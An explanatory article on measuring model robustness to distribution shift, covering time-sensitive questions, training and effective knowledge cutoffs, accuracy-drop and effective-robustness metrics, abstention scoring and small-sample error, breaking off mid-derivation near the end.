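# Evaluating Model Robustness to Distribution Shift with Time-Sensitive Questions

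## Distribution shift and time-sensitive questions

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it receives in testing or in use. Standard evaluation assumes there is no shift. A developer shuffles a dataset, trains the model on one part and counts its errors on the rest. That count is a fair estimate of later errors only if later inputs come from the same source under the same conditions. Such inputs are called in-distribution, and all others are called out-of-distribution (OOD). A model is robust to a shift if it keeps working on the OOD inputs.

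Language models nearly always operate under distribution shift, since their training text comes from the past and people use them in the present. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured three large collections of web text, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. Documents grew longer over the years, and their topics, grammar and meaning moved further and further from those of 2013. A direct way to test how such shift affects a model is to ask it time-sensitive questions, whose answer or answerability depends on when someone asks them. The news is a constant source of these questions. A wrong answer about last week's election may mean something different from a wrong answer about an election in 1997.

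### How a distribution can shift

Statisticians describe a dataset by its joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of input x occurring with correct output y. For a spam filter, x is an email and y is "spam" or "not spam". For a question-answering model, x is a question and y is its correct answer. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) differs between training and use. Because the joint distribution factors as P(x) · P(y | x) or as P(y) · P(x | y), one factor can change while the other stays the same.

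In covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) changes while the rule P(y | x) linking inputs to outputs stays the same. Thomas and colleagues recall an early American handwriting recognition contest whose training samples came from Census workers and whose official test samples came from high-school students. The correct label for a character did not depend on who wrote it, but systems with under 1% error on the Census workers' writing did much worse on the students'.

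Label shift is a change in P(y), the frequency of each output, while the inputs typical of each output stay the same. Influenza causes much the same symptoms in January as in July, but far more patients with a cough have it in January. A diagnostic model trained on summer patients will therefore miss cases in winter. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania connect label shift with tasks that infer a cause from its effects, such as diagnosing a disease from its symptoms.

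Concept shift (or concept drift) is a change in P(y | x), so the same input now calls for a different output. A standard example, given in Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, is that the usual American name for soft drinks depends on the region. Concept shift can also happen over time. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, cites a word that once signalled a negative opinion and then became slang for something good.

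Time can cause shift through any of these routes, which is why the Pennsylvania notes treat "temporal" shift as largely a separate property. Not every change in dated text reflects a change in the world. When Common Crawl, the public web archive behind the three collections that Thomas and colleagues studied, widened its coverage in 2017, the number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two.

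### Four kinds of time-sensitive question

Some questions concern events that happened after the model's training data end. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, collected 1,713 questions that nobody could have answered accurately before the events were reported. One asks who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024 (Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare). Formally, this is covariate shift, because questions about the shooting had practically no chance of appearing in earlier text, and the answer does not change once the event has happened.

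Other questions concern a fact that has changed. The wording of "Who is the prime minister?" stays the same after an election brings in a new prime minister, but the correct answer changes, so this is concept shift. However, the classification depends on what counts as the input. If the question includes the date ("Who was prime minister in October 2026?"), the answer is fixed, and the shift is a covariate shift because the date is new to the model. Many time-sensitive questions contain no wording that shows they depend on time. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers needs intervention. The model relied on outdated American thresholds and expressed no doubt, although the European Union had adopted that value as its limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's cutoff, which they estimate was October 2023.

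A question can also concern a fixed past fact tied to a date, such as which horse won the 2021 Grand National. For a model whose training text covers 2021, such a question may involve no shift, or only a mild covariate shift if that text is sparse. It tests whether the model attaches facts to the right dates. It is also a useful control, because if a model cannot name the winners of races well inside its training period, its failures on recent races reveal little about the effect of time.

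Finally, some questions are about outcomes not yet known, such as what a company will earn next quarter. No document contains the answer, so P(y | x) is spread over possible outcomes, and a good response is an estimate or a probability. Any shift is either in the circumstances, which may be unlike those of the past (covariate shift), or in the relation between the evidence and the outcome (concept shift).

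In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested models' recall of company results separately from their ability to predict them. They asked for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large American companies, giving the models only the company's name and the quarter in the recall condition, and the financial records that were public before the quarter began in the forecasting condition. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of July 2026, recalled 87% of the results disclosed before its knowledge started to fade and 31% of those disclosed after the fading was complete. Its forecasting error roughly doubled between the same two periods, but so did that of an older control model, which suggests that the later quarters were harder to predict. The experiment therefore found no detectable effect of the knowledge boundary on Sol's forecasting, although a sample of 50 companies could miss a modest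 one. For two of the four models tested, the fall in recall, net of the control, was too small to be significant.

### Missing knowledge and unfamiliar style

Most research on robustness deals with inputs in an unfamiliar form. For example, a model might be asked whether a critic liked a film, given a review written in a heavy dialect. The review and a general command of the language provide everything needed to answer, so a wrong answer is a failure to generalise, and a more capable model will get it right.

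The question about the hotel shooting is the reverse case. Its wording is ordinary, and a model will have seen thousands of sentences like it, but the model lacks the name the question asks for. However well it generalises, it cannot recover that name from text written before the event, so without outside help its best response is to decline. A low score on such questions is therefore expected of a well-behaved model and is weak evidence of fragility. This matters for measures such as effective robustness (accuracy on the shifted test beyond what accuracy on the standard test would predict), which assume that a better model could have scored higher.

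The two problems sometimes occur together. A social media post from 2026 may use new slang to comment on new events, and a model that misreads it may lack the vocabulary, the facts or both.

### Training cutoff and effective cutoff

Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date after which no text entered the training data, and evaluators need such a date to tell which questions lie beyond a model's knowledge. A single date can be misleading, and some developers now give two. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a documentation page, lists a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Both are June 2026 for Fable 5.1. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of its training data at July 2025. Such a gap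 is unsurprising because people keep writing about an event for years, and the last months before a cutoff are thinly covered.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the idea of an effective cutoff, which they define separately for each source in the training data. It is the date of the version of that source that best matches the model. Their method relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) w₁ … wₙ,

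perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ),

and a low value means that the text is familiar. Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed a model's perplexity on the opening of each version, discarded the most extreme values and averaged the rest by month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

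For three models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that contains a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, the lowest point was in March 2020, as expected. For RedPajama, whose training data include a 2023 copy, the lowest point was in mid-2019.

Because RedPajama's data are public, Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the data were versions from before 2023. New releases of Common Crawl contain much old text, and deduplication, which is meant to remove repeats, had missed many copies, some of which differed only in spacing or citation numbers. The Pile did not have this problem because its makers had deliberately included the 2020 Wikipedia copy three times. A model trained on a deduplicated Pile no longer had the sharp minimum, and its effective cutoff was earlier. The minima are often shallow, and Cheng and colleagues advise treating an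 effective cutoff as a range of dates.

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which commercial services often withhold. Later studies therefore ask questions tied to specific dates and look for the point where scores drop. Pęzik and colleagues used this method to place the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at September 2023, against a declared July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice, in February 2023 and December 2024, averaging 1.25 out of 2 before the first drop, 0.93 between the two and 0.05 after the second. The researchers suspect that an initial round of training ended in early 2023 and that a later update added less data. Refusals make the results harder to interpret, because a model may decline questions about events that its training data covered. Asking a model for its own cutoff is also unreliable. Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year earlier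 than both its developer's date and the measured one.

A model's effective cutoff can be later than its stated cutoff. Li and colleagues tested models from 2025 and 2026 on multiple-choice questions about financial facts, with 200 questions for each month. They found that GPT-6 Astra's effective cutoff was in June 2026, two months after the April 30 date on OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol's was four months after its stated date, but this estimate is less certain because resampling the questions moved it anywhere between March and June. The effective cutoffs for Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Claude Haiku models matched the stated months.

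The results differ from those of the earlier studies partly because the studies define the boundary differently. Li and colleagues date it to the month when accuracy has finished falling, whereas Cheng and colleagues use the month of best fit. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its June 2026 boundary. Its boundary also varied by subject, falling in March 2026 for questions about market movements and in June for questions about industries and supply chains.

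*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using a model's release date instead of its stated cutoff when evaluators need to be certain that the model cannot know something. The model's knowledge may extend a few months past the stated cutoff, but if its parameters stay frozen after release, it cannot have learned about anything after that date from training.

### Closed-book and open-book answering

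All these measurements are closed-book, meaning the model answers from its own parameters. In the tests by Li and colleagues, it received only the question, the four options and the instructions. In open-book answering, the model also gets documents or search results. The same model can work either way. For example, OpenAI lists web search among the tools GPT-6 Astra supports.

Letting a model search changes what a time-sensitive question measures. If the model has a good news article, a question about a recent event tests reading. A question about a changed fact also becomes easy, provided the model searches for it. Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search may not recognise that a question depends on time, as in the blood lead case, or may retrieve incomplete results. A question about an unknown outcome stays hard because a search can supply evidence but not the answer. An open-book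 score therefore measures the model and its search system together, while a closed-book score depends heavily on when the developer stopped collecting text. Later information can still leak into a closed-book test, even when the model's cutoff is accurate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points to system prompts, the standing instructions that a vendor places before the user's question, as one source of such leaks.

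### When a question counts as out-of-distribution

For a classifier with a fixed list of categories, "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has a strict meaning. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as data from none of the classes used in training, such as a photograph of a giraffe shown to a model that sorts cats from dogs. A general language model has no such list, and the same survey observes that the size of the training text makes it difficult to say what the model has not seen. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that when developers do not release their training data, outsiders cannot tell whether a given test set is OOD for the model. The test set may even be in the training data, a problem that researchers call contamination.

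One way to obtain out-of-distribution (OOD) text is to collect text published after a model's stated cutoff, a practice described in *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing language models. This is reasonable, but a recent publication date does not guarantee new information. Pęzik and colleagues used software to draw candidate questions from news reports. One candidate from April 2022 was about the winner of the 2021 Grand National, and another was about the date of Cinco de Mayo, which falls on the fifth of May every year. They checked about 8,400 candidates by hand and kept 1,713. A question can also have new content but a familiar form, in which case it tests for missing knowledge but provides little evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar inputs.

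Whether a question is out-of-distribution also depends on the model, so a benchmark loses that status as newer models are trained on later text. A question about the news of 2023 was out-of-distribution for a model whose training text ended in 2021, but for a 2026 model it is ordinary history, covered by three years of articles and encyclopaedia entries. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o could not answer the question about the hotel shooting because the shooting happened after its release, but the event falls well within the range of Claude Fable 5.1's training data. *LUNA* cautioned in 2023 that benchmarks of this type might soon be out of date. Li and colleagues address this by adding a new set of questions every month. Without such updates, the questions come to test knowledge of fixed past facts, and scores from 2023 and 2026 on the same test no longer measure the same thing.

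## How robustness to a shift is scored

Even when evaluators have questions that are out-of-distribution for every model they want to test, the usual ways of scoring the answers can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Accuracy, drops and groups

Accuracy under shift is the share of shifted questions that a model answers correctly. It matters most to someone choosing a model for inputs like those in the test, but it reflects general ability as well as robustness. Many studies therefore also give the model a standard test and subtract:

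accuracy drop = acc_std − acc_shift

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, imagine one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted test, but they would call the first more robust because it lost only 5 points, compared with 14 for the second. A small drop is not an achievement in itself, because a model that guesses among four options scores about 25% on both tests.

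The relative drop expresses the loss as a share of the starting accuracy:

relative drop = (acc_std − acc_shift) / acc_std

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% and one whose accuracy falls from 50% to 40% have each lost a fifth of their correct answers, although their drops are 18 and 10 points. The stronger model's error rate, however, nearly triples, from 10% to 28%, while the weaker model's rises only from 50% to 60%. If guessing earns 25%, the weaker model has lost 40% of its accuracy above chance (10 of 25 points), and the stronger model has lost 28% (18 of 65).

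Because these measures use totals, gains and losses on individual questions cancel out. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put irrelevant text, including meaningless made-up words, in front of benchmark questions. Overall accuracy changed little, but many individual predictions flipped. Detecting such flips requires the same questions in both conditions, which is possible when the questions are only reworded but not when one test is about last year's news and the other about this year's.

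A drop can also have causes other than the shift. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, wrote new test sets for SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are short stretches of a given passage. They split the gap between a model's error L on the original test set S and on a new test set S′ into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

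The sets S and S′ come from the sources D and D′. L(S) − L(D) measures how much developers have tuned their models to a familiar test, L(D) − L(D′) is the effect of changing the source, and L(D′) − L(S′) is the effect of chance in which questions ended up in the new set. If the standard questions have leaked into a model's training data, L(S) is too low and the accuracy drop looks larger than the shift alone would cause.

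Questions from the new source may also be harder. Miller and colleagues checked this by answering about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. On questions about Amazon reviews, their F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the reference answers) fell by 3.0 points, while the models' scores fell by an average of 17.4, so difficulty can explain only a small part of the models' loss. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) instead compares models tuned on the original prompts with "oracle" models tuned on the shifted ones. If the oracle does well, the shifted test is learnable and the other model's failure is due to its tuning data.

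*OODBench* (2026) tests models that take both images and text by comparing their performance drops on out-of-distribution images with their drops on images that are merely hard. Across 1,000 random samples of hard images, the drops always correlated at more than 0.9 with those on a reference set of hard images. The correlation was −0.65 for the out-of-distribution images. The failures on those images therefore followed a different pattern, although a correlation cannot identify the cause.

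An average can also conceal a group of inputs on which the model does badly. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of acc(g)

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of the correct label and an attribute that is irrelevant to it. In Waterbirds, a standard test, the label is the type of bird and the attribute is the background, so waterbirds on land form one group. A model that judges by the background does badly on that group but still has high average accuracy. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% by finding the training images that broke the usual pattern and giving them more weight. With the true group labels, worst-group accuracy was 85.8%.

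For time-sensitive questions, the groups could be months, subjects or countries. Small groups make the measure unreliable. In most datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), each minority group had two samples. A long search over training settings could produce a model that got both right by chance, and the researchers would then select it even though it generalised poorly.

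### Effective robustness

How much a model loses usually depends on how accurate it was to begin with. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed comparing each model with what is typical at its level of standard accuracy. They took a group of baseline models with no special training for robustness, measured each one's accuracy on both tests, and fitted a line β through the results. For any standard accuracy x, β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect. A model's score is its distance above or below the line:

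effective robustness = acc_shift − β(acc_std)

The method depends on an empirical finding, that on many pairs of tests ordinary models do lie close to a line.

Suppose the line is β(x) = 1.1x − 22, with accuracies in per cent, and consider three invented models:

| Model | Standard | Shifted | Drop | Relative drop | Expected | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 80 | 66 | 14 | 17.5% | 66 | 0 |
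| L | 95 | 82.5 | 12.5 | 13.2% | 82.5 | 0 |
| M | 80 | 71 | 9 | 11.3% | 66 | +5 |

The line implies a drop of x − (1.1x − 22) = 22 − 0.1x, which shrinks as standard accuracy x rises. K and L each lost exactly what a typical model of the same standard accuracy would lose, so L's smaller drop reflects its higher standard accuracy, not greater robustness. M has the same standard accuracy as K but scores five points higher under the shift, which general accuracy cannot explain.

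When the slope is below 1, more accurate models drop more. *SAGE* (2026) tested 12 language models on rewritten questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference. The open-source models scored between 53.67% and 71.79% on the original questions and between 31.83% and 37.60% on the rewritten ones, so the most accurate of them lost at least 34 points and the least accurate at most 22. *SAGE* concludes that scaling brings diminishing returns in robustness. However, a line with a slope below 1 might fit the same results. The best model's large drop would then be normal for its accuracy, and its effective robustness would be close to zero.

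A model can have an effective robustness of zero and still be harmed by the shift, as K was when it lost 14 points. If a shift damages every model in the same way, they all score about zero. A positive score can also come with worse performance, because a training method may lower standard accuracy so much that the expected shifted accuracy falls more than the actual one. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the shifted accuracy of a model trained with the method minus that of the same model trained without it. This measure is unrelated to the relative drop. On a test of similar video frames, models trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for the ResNet-50 models, a common type of image classifier.

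The same problem appears in newer vision-language models. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on natural variations in images. Versions of CLIP trained for robustness did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

### Why the axes are rescaled

The line 1.1x − 22 cannot hold everywhere. For a model with 10% standard accuracy, it predicts a shifted accuracy of −11%. Researchers usually avoid this by fitting the line to transformed accuracies. The logit of an accuracy p, written as a fraction, is

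logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

and it runs from minus infinity to plus infinity as p goes from 0 to 1. With expit as the inverse of the logit, the baseline becomes

β(x) = expit( w · logit(x) + b )

where w and b are the fitted slope and intercept. Predictions now always stay between 0 and 100%. The scale also gives more weight to gains near the top: going from 50% to 60% is the same distance as going from 90% to 93.1%. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, use the similar probit transform, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. They note that a bounded quantity can follow a straight line only over a limited range. Taori and colleagues chose the logit because it gave the best fit in their experiments.

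Whether a model appears robust can depend on the scale. For a model with 99% standard accuracy, a line through K and L predicts 92.3% accuracy on the shifted test if it is drawn on the logit scale and 86.9% if it is drawn on the raw scale. If the model scores 90% on that test, its effective robustness is −2.3 points on the logit scale and +3.1 points on the raw scale. The choice of scale matters most beyond the range of the baseline models, where the strongest models often lie.

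### How the baseline changes the result

A model's effective robustness depends on which models are used to fit the baseline. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to 78 of their 204 models, leaving out any with special robustness training or extra data. If the baseline had been fitted to models like M, M would have scored zero and K would have scored −5.

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models, using SQuAD as the standard test and 15 other datasets as shifted tests. Their baseline was the trend line for models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD. Models that were only prompted, with or without a few examples, scored well above that line. The best fine-tuned model and the best model prompted with examples did about equally well on the shifted tests, but the fine-tuned model had lower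 effective robustness because it scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD.

The choice of standard test can reverse which models appear more robust. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models did when the standard test was made from YFCC. Each group had lower accuracy on the standard test that did not match its training data, which lowered the accuracy expected of it on the shifted test.

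Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both standard tests at once, which replaces the line with a plane:

β(x, y) = expit( w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b )

For CLIP models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points with one standard test to 0.00 with two. On a shifted test of drawings, sculptures and other depictions, the fit explained 98% of the variation with two standard tests, up from 22% with one. This is strong evidence that the models' apparent advantage came from the choice of standard test. Awadalla and colleagues' prompted models may have benefited in the same way, since their training data did not come from SQuAD, but checking this would require a second standard test that matches the data they were trained on.

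The two-test method requires evaluators to know what each model trained on. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly apply to models with private training data, which include most commercial language models. Newer studies of language models often make simpler comparisons. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* reports an average performance loss of 73% across 192 shifts between times, user groups and regions, but does not place the models on a common line. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) finds that standard benchmarks still compare models reasonably well when the questions are paraphrased, but overstate how well the models perform.

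Sometimes there is no useful line to fit. On Camelyon17, which tests whether models can detect tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital, Miller, Taori and colleagues found that models with 95% standard accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% on the shifted test. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can make shifted accuracy fall as standard accuracy rises. The way a test is built can also bend the line. ImageNet-A includes only images that one particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance, while among stronger models each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

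Effective robustness is harder to interpret when questions cover events after the training cutoff. Taori and colleagues limited their natural shifts to images whose labels people had checked, so that an ideal classifier could do about equally well on both tests. But closed-book models all score near the guessing rate on events they never read about, so the line fitted to their scores is almost flat. A model with a later cutoff will score above that line and appear robust only because it has read more recent text. Effective robustness is more informative when every model has the necessary facts, for example in an open-book test with the same documents for all.

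### Scoring with abstention

If models may decline to answer, accuracy alone does not distinguish a wrong answer from "I don't know". Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 45 right. Model B answers 20, gets 16 right and declines the other 80.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 45% | 16% |
| Accuracy over answered questions | 45% | 80% |
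| Refusal rate | 0% | 80% |
| Score with one point off per error | −10 | +12 |

A scores much higher on accuracy over all questions, but it also made 55 errors to B's 4. Accuracy over answered questions favours B, but a model could reach 100% by answering one easy question and declining the rest. This measure also compares the models on different questions, and A might have done just as well on the 20 that B answered.

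A penalty for errors puts both considerations into one number:

score = number right − λ · number wrong

Here λ is the penalty for an error relative to the value of a correct answer. With λ = 1, B wins by 22 points. The models tie at λ = 29/51, or about 0.57, and A wins below that. A model with probability p of being right gains on average by answering if p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which means p > λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 it should answer when it is more than 50% confident, and with λ = 3 when it is more than 75% confident. With no penalty it should always guess. On a test with four options, λ = 1/3 makes random guessing score zero on average, and A still wins by 26.7 to 14.7. Evaluators therefore have to choose λ to reflect how much harm an error does in use, and they should tell the models the rule so that the models can decide when to answer. When a model gives a probability instead of an answer,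 evaluators can use a rule such as the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome.

Some studies report accuracy and refusals separately. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) gives models open-ended questions from 2023, within their training period, and from August 6 to December 31, 2025, after all their cutoffs. A model should refuse more of the later questions because its training data does not cover them. The 2023 questions are a necessary control, because a model that refuses everything would have a perfect refusal rate on the later ones.

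Interpreting a drop in accuracy also requires knowing how often the model declined to answer. Suppose two models each get 80% of the old questions right and 5% of the new ones, a drop of 75 points. If the first declined 90% of the new questions and the second declined none, the first answered 5% of them wrongly and the second 95%. The two models look equally fragile by accuracy drop, but a user could rely on only the first to decline when it does not know the answer.

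### Sampling error on small dated tests

A weekly news test may have only about 30 questions, so luck has a large effect on the score. For n independent questions and an accuracy of p, the 95% interval extends roughly

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

in each direction. For a model that gets 18 of 30 right (60%), that is 17.5 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 78%. By comparison, the average interval was ±0.6 F1 points on the 7,938 questions in Miller, Krauth and colleagues' new Wikipedia test.

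The formula fails near 0% and 100%, where scores on very recent events often fall. A model that gets 0 of 30 questions right has an interval of zero width, as if its true accuracy were certainly zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Taori and colleagues use, is calculated from the exact probability of each possible number of correct answers. For 0 of 30, it runs from 0% to 11.6%.

A drop is less certain than a single score because it combines the error in two scores. If a model gets 80% on 30 old questions and 60% on 30 new ones, its drop is 20 points with an interval of ±22.6, so the true drop could be zero. Worst-group accuracy tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. With 30 questions a week, a model whose true accuracy is always 70% would typically score about 56% in its worst week out of 12, by chance alone.

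Pooling weeks narrows the interval in proportion to the square root of the number of questions, so halving the interval takes four times as many questions. At 60% accuracy, four weeks give ±8.8 points and a full year gives ±2.4. Distinguishing M's five-point advantage from zero would take about 320 shifted questions, or 11 weeks' worth, even if M's standard accuracy and the baseline line were known exactly. When two models answer the same questions, evaluators can learn more from a small set by looking only at the questions that exactly one model gets right. But if there are six such questions and one model gets five of them right, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time.

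These figures hold only if the questions are independent, but news questions often come in clusters. A model with no training data about an election will probably miss every question about it. If 30 questions cover 10 events with three questions each, and results within an event correlate at 0.5, the set provides only as much information as 15 independent questions, and the interval around a score of 60% widens to about ±25 points.

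Pooling also makes it harder to see when a model's knowledge ran out. Averaging accuracy over a year of questions gives a precise figure but doesn't show whether accuracy fell in March or in September. Finding the month means scoring each month separately, on about 130 questions. At 60% accuracy, that gives an interval of ±8.4 points, or wider if the questions are clustered.

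## Test sets drawn from other sources

Researchers developed most of these scoring methods in experiments that keep the task fixed and change the source of the inputs. For example, they might test a model that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories on new photographs from the same website, drawings of the same objects, or pictures of them taken from odd angles. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2023, and newer models have long since surpassed the ones they tested, but later studies of how model performance changes over time use the same designs.

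### Rebuilding ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been choosing and tuning models on the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years, so high scores might have resulted from models being fitted to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by following the original procedure to build a second test set, ImageNetV2. They searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied much of ImageNet, for pictures uploaded in roughly the same period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then viewed grids of 48 candidates and selected every picture that belonged to a given category. The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency. Because the grids also contained pictures from the old test set, Recht and colleagues could choose new ones with matching frequencies. ImageNetV2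 has 10,000 images, ten per category.

Models spanning a decade of research all lost accuracy, typically 11 to 14 points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance cannot explain this, since the 95% interval on 10,000 images is about ±1 point. Tuning to the old images is also an unlikely cause. If it were responsible, the newest models, which had gone through the most tuning, should have lost the most. The fitted line was

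acc_new = 1.11 · acc_old − 20.2

so each point gained on the old test came with 1.11 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concede that this check would miss any tuning that cost every model the same amount.

They suspected the workers' judgements instead, and built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures using different selection rules:

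| Selection rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets have correct labels and come from one website, yet average accuracy on them differs by 14 points. Pictures that fewer workers select are harder for the models, so a small change in the selection rule can produce or remove the whole drop.

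Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was flawed because selection frequencies based on a few workers are noisy. Suppose ten workers judge each picture. A picture that 60% of all workers would select gets exactly seven votes about a fifth of the time. If the pool contains many such pictures, a large share of those with seven votes are harder than their vote count indicates, so a set matched on votes is harder than the original. Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the frequencies and corrected for the bias, which left 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

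The models' errors on these images are still real. Taori and colleagues cite evidence that people classify the images in both sets about equally well. But the episode shows that a rebuilt test can easily become harder by accident, and anyone updating last year's questions runs the same risk.

### Artificial corruptions and natural shifts

Altering existing images takes much less work than collecting new ones. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, and compression artefacts to ImageNet's test images at several strengths. Each altered image keeps its label and can be compared with the original, so any change in the model's answer must come from the alteration. However, few real inputs look like this, and Recht and colleagues point out that ImageNet itself contains few pictures of falling snow.

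Tests of natural shift use unmodified images. For ObjectNet, crowd workers photographed everyday objects against random backgrounds, in rotated positions and from unusual viewpoints. It shares 113 categories with ImageNet. Some of its labels are doubtful, but Taori and colleagues report that a substantial drop in accuracy remains after accounting for them. WILDS collects shifts from practical applications. In its wildlife task, iWildCam, a model identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras at locations absent from the training data, where the angle, lighting and background all differ.

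If robustness to corruptions carried over to natural shifts, developers could rely on corruption tests, which are easier to run. Taori and colleagues tested this on 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Of these models, 86 used a special method for increasing robustness, such as training on altered images. Among nonstandard models, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. For robustness to adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to pixels to cause errors, the correlation was −0.05. Robustness to a few individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than average robustness across corruptions did. However, models trained on images with altered brightness had no substantial effective robustness on the natural shifts between datasets, so the link is probably not causal.

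Robustness did sometimes transfer. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other depictions of objects, models trained with two image-altering methods combined had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 and also did better on the shifted images than the same model without that training. Pictures in which an object's texture and style are changed may resemble the training alterations more than new Flickr photographs do. "Robust to corruptions" is therefore a poor general label for a model, although it can describe how the model will do on a particular kind of image.

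Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, a model that also used 300 million Google images lost 7.5 points, compared with the 8.6 predicted from its standard accuracy. Another model trained on the same 300 million images gained nothing (its effective robustness was −0.23). When Taori and colleagues removed images or whole categories from ImageNet's training set, accuracy changed but effective robustness did not, so the quantity of data could not fully explain the gains.

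### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues tested whether the line that Recht and colleagues found for ImageNetV2 was peculiar to rebuilt datasets. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran over 100,000 evaluations. On ImageNetV2, a line on the probit scale explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data. On FMoW, a WILDS task that classifies land use from satellite images, it explained 98.4%. The fit was looser for the wildlife photographs, at 88.1% for models first trained on ImageNet and 53.6% for models trained from scratch. Exceptions include the hospital data of Camelyon17 and images with certain kinds of noise.

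Very different methods fell on the same line. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories, these included deep networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare a new image with stored examples. Training for longer, changing the settings or using anywhere from 1% to 80% of the training data moved a model along the line but not off it. Existing theory only limited how far the two accuracies could differ, depending on how different the two distributions were, so it gave no reason to expect a line.

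Recht and colleagues had offered one simple model of how a line could arise. Suppose the difficulty of the images in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a model with skill s classifies an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative curve. Averaging over the images gives

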